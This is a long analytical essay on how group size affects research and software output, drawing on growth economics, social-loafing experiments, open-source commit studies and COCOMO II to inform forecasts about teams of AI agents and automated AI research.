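The number of independent estimates that a group's estimates are equivalent to is the variance of one estimate divided by the variance of the group's average. If the correlation between estimates, ρ, is zero, 20 estimates count as 20. If ρ is 0.2, 5 estimates count as 2.8 independent ones, 20 count as 4.2 and 100 count as 4.8. The number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is five in this case, however many people the group adds.

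The formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, with ρ in place of σ, but it describes accuracy rather than speed. It applies to averages, not to additive labor, picking the best of several attempts, or tasks that depend on the weakest member. If correlations differ between pairs, their average can be used for ρ as long as the variances are equal. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares. If every engineer expects the project to take half as long as it will, averaging more of their estimates makes the group more certain without correcting the error.

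Researchers can check the formula by comparing the errors of averages from groups of different sizes. If errors keep shrinking well past the limit of 1/ρ, the researchers have overestimated the correlation, or the members are not equally correlated.

Singer and Garzino Demo argue that diverse groups of AI agents would search more widely for solutions and be slower to settle on a wrong one. Their example is the long dispute over stomach ulcers. An influential mid-20th-century study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and most researchers accepted that excess acid was to blame. A few kept working on the bacterial hypothesis, which turned out to be correct.

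This is a plausible reason to expect varied agents to add more than identical ones on hard research problems, but it provides no estimate of how much more. Historical successes are also a selective sample, because they leave out the dissenting groups that spent years on wrong ideas.

### Researchers in growth economics

Economists face the same question for whole fields of research, where the members may never meet. A standard equation, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* traces to the economist Charles Jones in 1995, relates the growth of technology to the number of people working on it. In the notation of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), it is

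growth rate of A = constant × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology and S is the number of researchers. The exponent β (unrelated to Gunther's β) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances, and λ is the scaling exponent for researchers working at the same time. Jones allows λ to be below 1 because the more people work on a subject at once, the more often two of them find the same thing.

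*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* sets λ at 0.75. Twice as many researchers then make progress 1.7 times as fast, and 100 times as many make it 32 times as fast. Even with this penalty, the paper calculates that a decade of rapid growth in AI research labor would raise productivity about 50-fold, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate.

However, λ is hard to measure from history. When research effort grows steadily, technology eventually grows λ/β times as fast. The paper assumes research effort grew by about 4% a year and sets β at 2.4, which implies technological growth of 1.25% a year. A λ of 1 and a β of 3.2 imply the same rate. We can separate the effect of duplicated research from that of ideas getting harder to find only if the number of researchers changes suddenly, and by enough to affect progress before ideas get noticeably harder to find.

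The meaning of λ also varies between models. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to a combination of researchers and computing power and describes it as a possible "parallelization penalty". In that model, adding researchers without adding computing power can cause a loss on top of this penalty.

The equation's most important assumption is that λ stays the same regardless of the number of researchers. Gunther's law shows how misleading that could be. In the worked example above, a 1% increase in members raises output by 0.76% at a size of 5, 0.24% at 20 and 0% at 31. Someone who studied only teams of about five could reasonably conclude that the exponent was 0.75, and would then expect 100 people to produce 32 times as much as one person, whereas Gunther's formula gives 6.3 times as much.

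Researchers in a field do not all need to coordinate with each other the way members of a single team do, so output may never fall with size as it does in Gunther's law. But the exponent could still decline as the field grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that a fast-growing population of AI researchers might take up the most divisible tasks first, leaving later ones with work that is harder to divide.

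### A ceiling on usable research labor

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (July 2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that a declining exponent is not enough, because research can only go so fast at any given time. The piece summarizes his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (Trammell 2026).

He starts from a difference between making goods and making discoveries. A company that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output by building a second identical factory. A second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because a discovery only needs to be made once. More researchers help only if somebody can divide the research into different useful tasks and then combine the results.

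Trammell gives the example of a factory where engineers are trying to make robots more cheaply. No number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over. In Jones's equation, however, a large enough S would double productivity in that time, since S^λ has no upper limit.

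Trammell therefore adds a second input, which he calls parallelization technology. This is anything that allows more researchers to work at once, such as a simulator that can test many factory layouts simultaneously, or software that coordinates AI agents. The scarcer input, researchers or parallelization technology, determines the effective amount of research.

He then considers what happens once AI systems do all AI research, so better algorithms let more AI researchers run on the same chips. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers, the ceiling makes no difference, and the usual models hold. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than the technological frontier, progress accelerates, though less than those models predict. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without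 making it rise indefinitely.

In a simplified version of the model, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A, which now stands for the quality of algorithms, and the ceiling on usable researchers rises in proportion to A^γ. While the number of researchers is below the ceiling, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β), so it accelerates if λ exceeds β. Once it reaches the ceiling, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λγ − β). For example, if λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, growth accelerates without a ceiling, but with one it accelerates only if γ is above two-thirds, which means that each doubling of algorithm quality must raise the number of usable researchers by at least 59%.

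Nobody has a good estimate of γ. Trammell believes a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If he is right, historical growth rates contain little information about the ceiling, since it rarely mattered. He also expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experimental records without years of training. This could raise the ceiling a great deal in one step but would not remove it, and some experiments would still consist of computations that have to wait for earlier ones.

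The argument is about the number of researchers, and Trammell accepts that AI could speed up research in other ways, such as by developing better judgment about which experiments to run. He also notes that copies of one model currently share the same biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes a different ceiling, set by the tasks that only humans can do. Research capacity cannot exceed L × h^(−1/(1 − ε)), however much computing power there is, where L is the amount of human labor, h is the share of tasks that only humans can do, and ε measures how easily one task can substitute for another. With h at 10% and ε at 0.5, the limit is 100 times L. This ceiling disappears when AI can do every task, but Trammell's remains, which is why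 he expects his to matter most after full automation.

The two explanations therefore predict different results for a group made up entirely of AI agents. If Trammell is right, adding agents while their tools and methods of coordination stay fixed should eventually stop speeding up research, even when no step needs a human. He proposes an experiment with growing populations of agents to look for that point. If progress instead kept rising by the same proportion with every doubling of the population, the experiment would rule out a ceiling only up to the largest group tested.

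## Laboratory experiments on human groups

Researchers have long experimented on groups of people in the way that Trammell proposes for AI agents. Because the researcher sets the size of each group, a difference in output between large and small groups is unlikely to have another cause. In a company, by contrast, managers may give the hardest projects to the largest teams. But the experiments are less realistic than company work, since most last between a few seconds and an hour.

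### Pulling on a rope

The earliest data come from Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who in the 1880s measured how well workers could push or pull a load. Latané, Williams and Harkins report in *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (1979) that in his experiments one person pulled with an average force of 63 kilograms, three people with 160 and eight with 248. Groups of three therefore pulled with 85% of three times the solo force, and groups of eight with only 49% of eight times that force.

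For decades, psychologists knew Ringelmann's study only from a short German summary published in 1927, and some thought he was a German psychologist. *Ringelmann rediscovered* (Kravitz and Martin, 1986) describes the original article. Ringelmann was only secondarily interested in comparing groups with individuals. He attributed the loss of output per person in groups to poor coordination, but recognized that motivation could also matter.

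The scaling exponent is 0.85 for Ringelmann's groups of three and 0.66 for his groups of eight, so no single exponent fits even a task as simple as pulling a rope. Steiner noticed that the loss was proportional to the number of pairs in the group. Each pair reduces the total by about 0.145 of one person's pull, so a group of three, with three pairs, loses 0.4 of one person's pull, and a group of eight, with 28 pairs, loses four people's pull. The rule implies that total force would peak at seven or eight people and fall to zero at 15, so it cannot hold for groups that large.

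Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, repeated the test with 102 male students in 17 groups of six. They built a frame with footrests and a taut rope to stop people from slipping or pulling at an angle. The students pulled for up to six seconds at a time, alone and in groups of every size up to six. Output per person fell to 91% of the solo figure in pairs and 82% in groups of three, but only to 78% in groups of six. The differences between groups of three and larger groups could have been due to chance. Six people pulled 4.7 times as hard as one, whereas the rule based on pairs predicts 3.8. Ingham and colleagues suspect that their better equipment removed some of the coordination problems.

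### Separating lost effort from lost coordination

A group can produce less than its members would produce in total working alone, either because they get in each other's way or because each of them tries less hard. The distinction matters when using human results to predict what AI agents will do. Any team can coordinate badly, but slacking off because others are helping may be unique to people.

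Ingham and colleagues ran a second study with sham groups to separate losses caused by poor coordination from those caused by reduced effort. Each of 36 students pulled blindfolded at the front of the rope, believing that as many as five others were pulling behind him. The others were accomplices who swayed the rope slightly and made sounds of exertion but did not pull. Because only one person was pulling, any loss had to come from reduced effort.

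Latané and colleagues did the same with shouting. Six groups of six men wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of people shouting, so none could tell whether the others were making noise. Each man shouted alone, in real groups of two and six, and in sham groups of the same sizes.

In a real group of six, sound pressure per person was 36% of the solo level, a loss of 64 percentage points. In a sham group of six, it was 74%. Reduced effort therefore accounts for 26 points of the loss, and poor coordination for the other 38. The table splits the loss the same way for both studies.

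| Task and group size | Real group, output per person | Sham group, output per person | Lost effort (points) | Lost coordination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rope, 2 | 91% | 90% | 10 | −1 |
| Rope, 3 | 82% | 85% | 15 | 3 |
| Rope, 6 | 78% | 86% | 14 | 8 |
| Shouting, 2 | 66% | 82% | 18 | 16 |
| Shouting, 6 | 36% | 74% | 26 | 38 |

Latané and colleagues conclude that reduced effort caused virtually all of the loss in rope pulling. That is fair for groups of two and three, but in groups of six, reduced effort explains only 14 of the 22 percentage points lost. The rope figures also have two weaknesses. The real and sham groups came from different studies with different people, and Ingham and colleagues warn against comparing them strictly. Students who were not pulling also stood and watched, so someone who pulled alone had the largest audience and may have tried harder because of it.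 The shouting experiment avoids both problems.

When people shout out of step, their sound waves partly cancel, and the combined pressure rises only with the square root of the number of voices. Six people shouting at full strength would each register about 41% of the pressure of one person shouting alone. In an earlier experiment without sham groups, Latané and colleagues measured 71%, 51% and 40% per person for groups of two, four and six. The square-root rule gives 71%, 50% and 41%, so that experiment alone is not evidence that anyone tried less hard. Acoustics also explain much of the "coordination loss" in the table, which therefore has little bearing on teams that write software.

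This objection doesn't apply to the sham results, because only one person was shouting. Latané and colleagues fitted a power law to them in which effort per person is proportional to group size to the power −0.14, so total effort scales with an exponent of 0.86. Under this law, each person in a group of 100 would make about half the effort they make alone. But neither study tested groups larger than six, and in the rope study effort per person stopped falling beyond three people.

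Both designs may also exaggerate how much people slack off in ordinary teams. The same men performed alone and in groups, so they could save their strength for the solo trials, when the researchers could see each man's output. Latané and colleagues expected the loss to disappear if individual contributions to the group were also visible and rewarded.

### Teams on a complex task

In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016) chose a task closer to a real project than shouting, which can't be divided into parts and doesn't require people to know what others are doing. Teams had an hour to read 1,567 Twitter messages about a typhoon that struck the Philippines in 2012 and record each case of damage with its type and location. Mao and colleagues randomly assigned 258 participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace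 for small jobs, to 47 teams of one to 32 people. Members could chat and correct each other's entries, but nobody told them how to organize themselves.

Each team's score was the harmonic mean of its precision (P), the share of its reports that were correct, and its recall (R), the share of 49 verified events that it found. This mean, 2PR / (P + R), is low if either is low. For example, a team with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 scores 0.18.

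Scores rose with the hours of labor available, up to the largest teams. Many members of the larger teams complained that there were too many people to coordinate, yet these teams still did better than smaller ones. The gains appeared to shrink with size, but the evidence for this is weak (p ≈ 0.15). The score also cannot exceed one, so it would have to flatten eventually even if the amount of useful work kept rising.

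People in the largest teams put in about 30% less effort than people working alone, even though each person's pay depended on both their own active time and the team's score. They also spent less time classifying events and more on the easier job of discarding irrelevant messages. Mao and colleagues measured effort by counting actions and weighting each type by its average duration, so five minutes spent reading colleagues' entries without clicking would count as no effort. Some of the 30% may therefore be time spent on coordination, which the experiment could not separate from slacking because it had no sham groups.

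Mao and colleagues tested whether working together helped by pooling the reports of people who had worked alone and scoring each pool as if it were a team. Small pools did better than real teams of the same size, but the pools' scores peaked at around eight person-hours and then fell. With 16 or more people, real teams scored 0.535 on average and pools scored 0.348. Adding independent workers made it more likely that someone had reported an event correctly, but it also added wrong reports that nobody removed. Members of real teams could reconcile conflicting entries as they worked.

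The result is good evidence that a large team needs some way to combine its work, but weaker evidence that people have to interact throughout. A single editor might have removed many of the errors by spending an extra hour or two on the pooled reports at the end. The pools also drew on only 18 solo workers. Any two pools of 16 share at least 14 people, so the low average for large pools depends heavily on who those 18 were.

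The largest teams roughly matched the map that 18 to 32 volunteers had produced in about 12 hours during the actual emergency. The comparison favored the teams because Mao and colleagues compiled the list of correct events from what their own teams had found, so a real event that only the volunteers noticed would have counted as a mistake.

### What to compare a group with

Ringelmann's groups of eight pulled with nearly four times the force of one person, but just under half the combined force of eight people pulling separately. The first comparison measures speed-up, which relates to team time, and the second measures efficiency, which relates to person-hours.

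A stricter test is whether a group can beat the best individual. *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) applied it to a puzzle in which people assign students to dormitory rooms while respecting constraints and preferences. According to *Empirica*, a paper on the experiment's software, participants first worked alone, which measured each person's skill, and later in teams that communicated by text. The University of Pennsylvania's summary of the study, *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform*, defines complexity as the number of components in a task and how much they depend on one another.

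On complex puzzles, groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one, according to a passage from the paper quoted by Knowledge at Wharton. This was not true on simple puzzles. In an MIT Sloan article, Almaatouq advises managers to use a group when they need a workable solution to a complex problem quickly, and independent solvers when the problem is simple.

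The comparison is with the best individual, so the result cannot be explained by groups being more likely to contain someone good. The result is much less favorable to groups when measured as speed-up. A group that only keeps pace with its fastest member has a speed-up of one relative to that person and uses several times the person-hours, so "efficient" cannot mean speed-up per member here. Groups had an advantage on the complex puzzles, but not one that would make team time much shorter than the solo time of a very good worker.

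Straub, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2020), in *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration*, reached a more negative conclusion. Their 195 participants identified animals in photographs from a national park in Mozambique. They all trained alone for half an hour, some on a wide range of animals and others on antelope species that are hard to tell apart. They then spent 45 minutes on pictures from the antelope set, either alone or in pairs. Straub and colleagues compared each pair's number of pictures and number of correct answers with the combined starting performance of its two members working separately.

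By this standard, pairs were slower than individuals whatever their training. Pairs who had both trained on antelopes improved at naming the species by 24%, compared with 40% for individuals with the same training. Working in pairs clearly helped only people without that training, who named species more accurately when their partner had it. Pairing made no consistent difference to accuracy on easier parts of the task, such as counting the animals.

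Pairs lost speed largely because the rules required partners to classify every picture together. To match two people working separately, a pair would have had to decide twice as fast as one person. A real team with a pile of photographs would split the pile. The experiment measures the value of a second opinion, and its finding that a second opinion is rarely worth the time is weak evidence about teams that can divide their work.

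The choice of comparison also affects the speed-up used to define a horizon for groups. Suppose that one person needs two hours for a task and another needs eight, and that METR would therefore put the task's solo time at four hours. If they work as a team and the slower person does nothing, they finish in two hours. Relative to the four-hour solo time, that is a speed-up of two and an efficiency of 100%. Relative to the faster person's time, the speed-up is one and the efficiency is 50%. Anyone who reports a speed-up for a small team should therefore say whose solo time it is based on.

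### Ten minutes each

The members of all these groups worked on a task at the same time. The decomposed horizon instead depends on how well people can take over from one another, and the closest test of that is a set of relay experiments by Ought, a research non-profit. From September to November 2018, each player spent ten minutes on a programming problem, then passed the code and notes to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. *Solving math problems by relay* reports that players solved some of the problems this way, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

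One player later described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes to read the problem and what others had tried. The player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained job in the notes. In a problem about prime numbers, for example, one such job was to write a fast check for whether a number is prime, which the player could do in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

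This fits the simple model of handovers used for the invented software project. If each person works for ten minutes, spending five of them reading doubles the total labor, spending nine multiplies it by ten, and spending all ten stops progress. A relay can therefore start well and stall as the notes get longer, unless somebody spends a turn shortening them. Players in at least one relay thought of this and wrote it into their document. A self-contained job avoids this problem because the time needed to understand it does not depend on how long the project has been running.

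The experiment did not measure the decomposed horizon itself, which would require testing several stint lengths. Ought tried only ten-minute stints, and no replication with longer ones seems to have followed. The project's lead thought the experiment showed little about the larger question, because the groups' difficulties could have come from the choice of problems, the players or the software.

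Better notes would probably help, but more explanation doesn't always. In the discussion of the relay report, one of its authors describes an experiment in which people passed on strategies for using a tool. Passing on a theory of why a strategy worked could make the next person do worse, possibly because that person experimented less.

### From one hour to several months

Short sessions exaggerate the share of time that teams lose to getting started. If a team spends 20 minutes deciding who does what, it loses a third of a one-hour session but less than 0.2% of a 200-hour project. Mao and colleagues suggest that an hour may have been too short for a useful division of labor to develop. The volunteer organization whose work they used as a benchmark had formed specialized teams over several years.

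Using strangers has a similar effect. Ingham and colleagues expected established teams to coordinate better than their students did, and asked whether members of a rowing crew would also be less inclined to slack off. But people in lasting groups can slack off too. Latané and colleagues contrast Israel's kibbutzim, where cows gave 21% more milk than cows in the country's other herds, with Soviet collective farms, where peasants' private plots produced 21% of the value of farm output on less than 1% of the land. Differences in land, equipment and hours could explain much of either figure, so the contrast shows at most that working together for years can turn out well or badly.

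Other problems of group work hardly arise within an hour. Members don't resign and take knowledge of the project with them, and design decisions don't turn out to be wrong months later. Only the relay experiments included turnover, and they made it far more frequent than in any real project. Because short sessions overstate some problems and leave out others, we cannot say whether large teams on long projects should do better or worse than these groups did.

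The experiments are more useful for showing what can happen in groups than for estimating how output scales in long projects, because their exponents depend on the task and come from a narrow range of group sizes. Sham groups show that people may try less hard merely because they believe others are helping, and the pooled crisis maps show that more contributors can make a result worse if nobody reconciles their work.

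Most of these studies also measured how much a group produced in a fixed time. Measuring team time instead requires fixing the job and recording how long groups of different sizes take to finish it. On long projects, that would take a lot of labor. Having one engineer and one team of eight each build the invented software project once would take 2,600 person-hours, slightly more than all the human attempts that Kwa and colleagues used for METR's 2025 suite combined.

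## Records of software and research teams

Studying existing projects is much cheaper than running such an experiment, and software projects have especially good records. Most use a program called Git, which saves every set of changes to the code, known as a commit, along with its author and date. Anyone can download the histories of open-source projects from the website GitHub. These projects have public code and often accept work from volunteers. Researchers can therefore follow hundreds of people over several years, but they can't control how many people work on each project.

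### Opposite results from open-source projects

Two groups at ETH Zurich studied the commit histories of software projects and disagreed about whether each developer produces more or less in a larger team. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, analyzed 164 projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. They divided each history into five-day windows and compared the number of commits in a window with the number of people who made them. On average, the number of commits rose in proportion to the number of active developers to the power 4/3, so twice as many developers made about 2.5 times as many commits, or 26% more each.

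One proposed explanation for total commits growing faster than team size is that one commit can trigger others, for example when a developer fixes a bug in a colleague's new code. The other is that a few developers contribute far more than everyone else, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. If the share of developers with more than r commits falls as 1/r^μ, and μ is below 1, the total for n developers typically grows as n^(1/μ). An exponent of 4/3 corresponds to a μ of 0.75. Under the second explanation, developers don't make their colleagues more productive, so a company could get much of the gain by finding a very prolific developer instead of building a larger team.

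Ingo Scholtes and two colleagues published the opposite result in 2016. They studied 58 popular projects, each with more than 50 developers, and measured output over seven days by the number of characters developers inserted, deleted or replaced. Their teams included everyone who had made a commit in the previous 295 days, because a developer who has been inactive for longer has less than a 10% chance of returning.

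*Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016) reports that output per member in the study by Scholtes and colleagues was proportional to team size to the power −0.86. Total output therefore grew as team size to the power 0.14, so doubling the team raised it by about 10%. Output per member still fell as teams grew when Scholtes and colleagues left out people who had made only one commit.

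In their reply, Maillart and Sornette point out that 134 of the 164 projects in the 2014 study had fewer than 50 developers. They conclude that their result holds for up to 30 to 50 people working at once, while the other group's result may hold for larger projects.

They also object to the use of averages. When a few people do most of the work, an average depends heavily on whether the sample includes them. This is a good reason to distrust precise exponents, but it does not reconcile the two results, because if total output grows with an exponent of 4/3, average output per developer must rise too.

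Scholtes and colleagues had also claimed that the number of commits must grow at least in proportion to the number of active developers, since each of them makes at least one. Maillart and Sornette give a counterexample in which five developers make 32 commits and 25 developers make 86, so five times as many developers make only 2.7 times as many commits. Their arithmetic is right, but the 2014 measure leaves out idle members, because a developer who makes no commits for five days does not count as active.

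### Whether the choice of projects explains the disagreement

In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) also suspected that the choice of projects was responsible. They counted about 162,000 active projects on GitHub, of which 90% had 15 or fewer members, so a random sample would include very few large teams. They divided the projects into ten size bands, from 2–4 members to 872–1,711, and drew 28 from each. After they removed copies and projects that were not mainly software, 201 remained.

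Gote and colleagues measured output over 42 weeks in eight ways, including the number of commits, lines and functions changed, and counted everyone who contributed code in those weeks as a member. By every measure, a team twice as large produced 13 to 21% less per member. When they adjusted for the number of teammates whose code each member edited, and for the share of edits that were to other people's code, the difference was 22 to 30%.

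The unadjusted loss is a better guide to what happens when a team grows. In larger teams, up to at least about 50 members, each member edits the code of more colleagues, and people who do this tend to produce more. The adjusted figure describes a team that grows while each member keeps editing the code of the same number of colleagues. The adjustment may also be partly circular, since someone who makes more edits will tend to edit more people's code.

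This pattern could explain why some researchers find that output per member rises with team size. If a sample contains mostly small teams, the larger ones may do better because their members collaborate more, even though size lowers output at any given level of collaboration. By two of the eight measures, output per member peaked at 7 or 19 people, but the peaks disappeared after the adjustment, and Gote and colleagues warn against treating either number as the best team size.

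*Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) applied both ETH methods to both sets of projects to test how much the choice of projects mattered. The table shows how many projects had rising output per member.

| Method | Projects from the 2014 study | Projects from the 2016 study |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette and colleagues | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Scholtes and colleagues | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |

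The result depends far more on the method than on the projects studied. Gut and Goldman found a bias in each method. They could reproduce the 2014 averages only by discarding every 250-day period in which the relationship between team size and output was not statistically significant at the 1% level. Because the test is for whether the exponent differs from zero, this filter tends to remove low exponents and raise the average. Including every period lowered the average exponent by about 15%, which would reduce 4/3 to about 1.14. They also learned that the 2014 study had counted edited files rather than commits.

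The 2016 method had the opposite bias. Developers often write code privately and upload it when they start a project on GitHub, before many others have joined. This makes small teams appear to produce a great deal in a few days. When Gut and Goldman ignored each project's first 330 days, the number of projects with rising output per member increased from 29 to 76, out of just over 200.

Even after both corrections, output per member was rising in 85% of projects by the 2014 method and in 37% by the 2016 method. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from how the two groups defined a team, which Gut and Goldman did not vary.

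Suppose a project has 20 regular developers. In quiet weeks, five of them make two commits each, and in busy weeks, ten make three each. Commits triple when the number of active developers doubles, which gives an exponent of 1.6, even though nobody has joined or left. Then 20 volunteers arrive, and each makes one small fix over the next 42 weeks. The team has doubled by the 2016 definition, but if quiet and busy weeks are equally common, its output has risen by only about 2%, so output per member has fallen by almost half. Neither the exponent nor the fall in output per member shows how much faster the project would go with 20 more full-time developers.

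### How large the loss is

In *Oops!... I did it again*, Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) repeated the 2022 analysis on ten of its projects, using four programs to extract the data. With all four, output per member was lower in larger teams, whether output was measured in commits, functions or Halstead effort, an estimate of how much mental work the code required.

The size of the loss was much less consistent. For each doubling of the team, commits per member fell by 27 to 31%, functions by 46 to 48% and Halstead effort by 51 to 57%. A loss of more than 50% means the larger team produces less in total. In the original data for the same ten projects, the loss in Halstead effort was only 22%. The four programs gave roughly similar results, so the choice of program cannot account for most of this difference. It may come from the analysis code, because part of it was missing and Hoess and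 colleagues had to reconstruct it.

| Study | Who counts as a member | Measure of output | Total output when the team doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sornette and colleagues | Anyone active in the same 5 days | Files edited in 5 days | 2.5 times |
| Scholtes and colleagues | Anyone active in the past 295 days | Characters changed in 7 days | 1.1 times |
| Gote and colleagues, unadjusted | Anyone active in the same 42 weeks | Eight measures over 42 weeks | 1.6 to 1.7 times |
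| Hoess and colleagues, unadjusted | Anyone active in the same period | Three measures | 0.9 to 1.5 times |

The 2022 study is the most useful of the four because it covers the full range of team sizes and measures members and output over the same period. Its unadjusted results correspond to a scaling exponent of 0.66 to 0.80 for total output. But all these studies count changes to the code, which are not always progress. If two developers keep rewriting each other's work, both look productive, so some of the effort lost to poor coordination can be counted as output.

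Coordination may still explain part of the loss. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) describes how developers in a team have to revise code that others wrote, and points to the growth of this overhead as one cause. In the 2022 study, teams whose members made a larger share of their edits to other people's code produced less.

Brooks's law is about adding people to a project that is already late. Researchers often present such results as tests of the law, but none of these studies recorded whether a project was late or how new members affected its completion date. In the 2022 data, larger teams produced more in total, which is evidence against the general claim that extra people slow projects down, but not against Brooks's narrower claim.

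### Effort and schedules in commercial projects

Companies record working hours and completion dates, which open-source projects usually do not. Barry Boehm and colleagues used data from 161 projects to calibrate COCOMO II, a model that managers use to estimate costs. In *Software Cost Estimation with COCOMO II* (2000), its two main equations are

effort = 2.94 × size^E × M

time = 3.67 × effort^F

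Effort is in person-months of 152 hours, size in thousands of lines of code, and time in calendar months. M adjusts for factors such as program complexity and staff experience. E depends on five ratings, including how well the team works together, and ranges from 0.91 to 1.23. F equals 0.28 + 0.2 × (E − 0.91). With average ratings, E is 1.10 and F is 0.318.

A project that needs 100 person-months of effort should therefore take 3.67 × 100^0.318, or about 16 months. Dividing effort by time gives an average team of about six people. With average ratings and M equal to 1, the program would have about 25,000 lines. A project needing 1,000 person-months would take 33 months and 30 people, so ten times the effort takes only about twice as long.

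An E of 1.10 means that a program twice as long takes 2.14 times the effort. Other commercial data are less clear. Gut and Goldman describe an analysis of industry projects by Lavazza and colleagues, who measured output in function points, a count of what a program does for its users. They discarded more than half of the data because its quality was so uneven. In most cases they found no reliable gain or loss from scale, but they did find gains for projects in the programming languages Java and Visual Basic, and losses for those in PL/I, an older language.

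COCOMO II's schedule equation roughly relates a project's person-hours to its team time, but the schedule it gives is not the shortest possible. Under the model, a manager can cut the usual time by a quarter by using 43% more effort. The 100 person-month project would then take 12 people 12 months, so nearly doubling the team speeds up the work by only a third.

The invented project from earlier shows how much longer the usual schedule can be than the shortest. The equation gives nearly eight months for its 1,600 person-hours, or about 10.5 person-months. That is longer than the lone engineer would need and about six times as long as the team of eight takes. COCOMO II describes how companies normally run projects, which for one this small means using fewer than two people, so it is little use for estimating how fast a well-staffed team could be.

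Effort also differs from solo time because it includes the hours a team spends on coordination. If larger teams are less efficient, solo time grows more slowly than effort, and team time rises faster with solo time than F suggests. If each doubling of a team lowers output per member by 13 to 21%, as in the unadjusted 2022 results, solo time is proportional to effort to the power 0.77 to 0.86. The exponent a, which relates team time to solo time, is then 0.37 to 0.41 instead of 0.32.

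At those values, if the team-time horizon doubled every seven months, the solo horizon would double about every 2.6 to 2.9 months. This calculation combines volunteers' projects with companies' usual schedules, so it only roughly indicates that a is well below 1 for large software projects. Faster-than-exponential growth would require that a keep falling as projects grow. The calculation cannot test this, because COCOMO II uses the same exponent for all projects with the same ratings, whatever their size.

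### Impact and output in science

Records of research teams are even further from measuring speed. *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. (This is Benjamin Jones, not the Charles Jones of the growth equation.) Between 1955 and 2000, the average number of authors per science and engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5. Teams' citation advantage also grew. Two-author papers received 1.30 times as many citations as single-author papers in the 1950s, and 1.74 times as many in the 1990s.

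A team can have a citation advantage on each paper without having higher output per member. If two people each spend as long on a joint paper as they would on a paper of their own, they give up two solo papers to write it and, at the 1990s ratio, get 13% fewer citations in total. If each spends only half as long, they can write two joint papers in the same time and get 74% more. The records don't include working hours, so we can't determine from them which case is closer to the truth.

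Larger teams may also produce a different kind of research. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They measured how far each one displaced the work it built on:

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

For a paper, i is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, j is the number that cite both it and its references, and k is the number that cite only its references. For example, if i is 60 and j and k are each 20, D is 0.4. A high value suggests that later researchers treated the paper as a new starting point, while a negative value suggests that they saw it as an extension of earlier work.

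Wu and colleagues found that small teams tended to produce more disruptive work, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas. Most of the difference remained when they compared the same people working in teams of different sizes, so differences between scientists don't explain most of it. But the same scientist may join a large team because a project calls for developing an established idea, as when physicists build a detector to test a known theory.

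Neither study gives a value for λ, the scaling exponent for researchers in Charles Jones's equation. Citations measure how much attention a result receives, and D measures how later authors use it. A large team could reach a result years earlier than a small one without scoring higher on either measure.

### How teams come to be large

In all these records, people chose team sizes to suit the work. Managers usually assign more people to harder projects, which can make large teams look less efficient than they are. Suppose that coordination takes no time, and that each developer writes 100 lines a day on easy projects but 50 on hard ones. If a manager gives the easy projects to pairs and the hard ones to teams of eight, output per member halves over two doublings of team size, a loss of 29% each time, even though the loss is due entirely to the difficulty of the projects. A loss of 29% per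 doubling is within the range that Gote and colleagues found after their adjustments.

A project's success can cause the opposite error. A useful open-source program attracts developers, and its users report more bugs and ask for more features, so the team and its output grow together. Someone looking only at the totals might conclude that the new members made everyone more productive.

Failed projects are also scarce in the data. Sornette and colleagues acknowledge that they studied top performers from a much larger population. Gote and colleagues required a recent commit, which excludes teams that grew too large to coordinate and gave up. If large teams fail more often than small ones, the surviving projects understate the disadvantages of size.

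Both ETH groups followed the same projects over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between projects, such as programming language. But a project's workload still changes. More people may become active before a release, for example, because there is more to do. A stronger comparison would use projects that gained or lost members for a reason unrelated to workload, such as a company closing one of its offices.

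## Controlled experiments on teams of AI agents

With AI agents, researchers can set a team's size independently of the workload, give every team the same job, and record every message between members. But a team of five usually does more computation than one agent, and it may make several separate attempts at the same problem, which improves the odds that one of them works. Both effects are separate from dividing the job among members, which is why team time falls below solo time.

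### Repeated attempts and extra computation

Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of completing a task. If five agents each try it separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. With ten agents it rises to 89%, even though no agent has helped another or done part of another's work.

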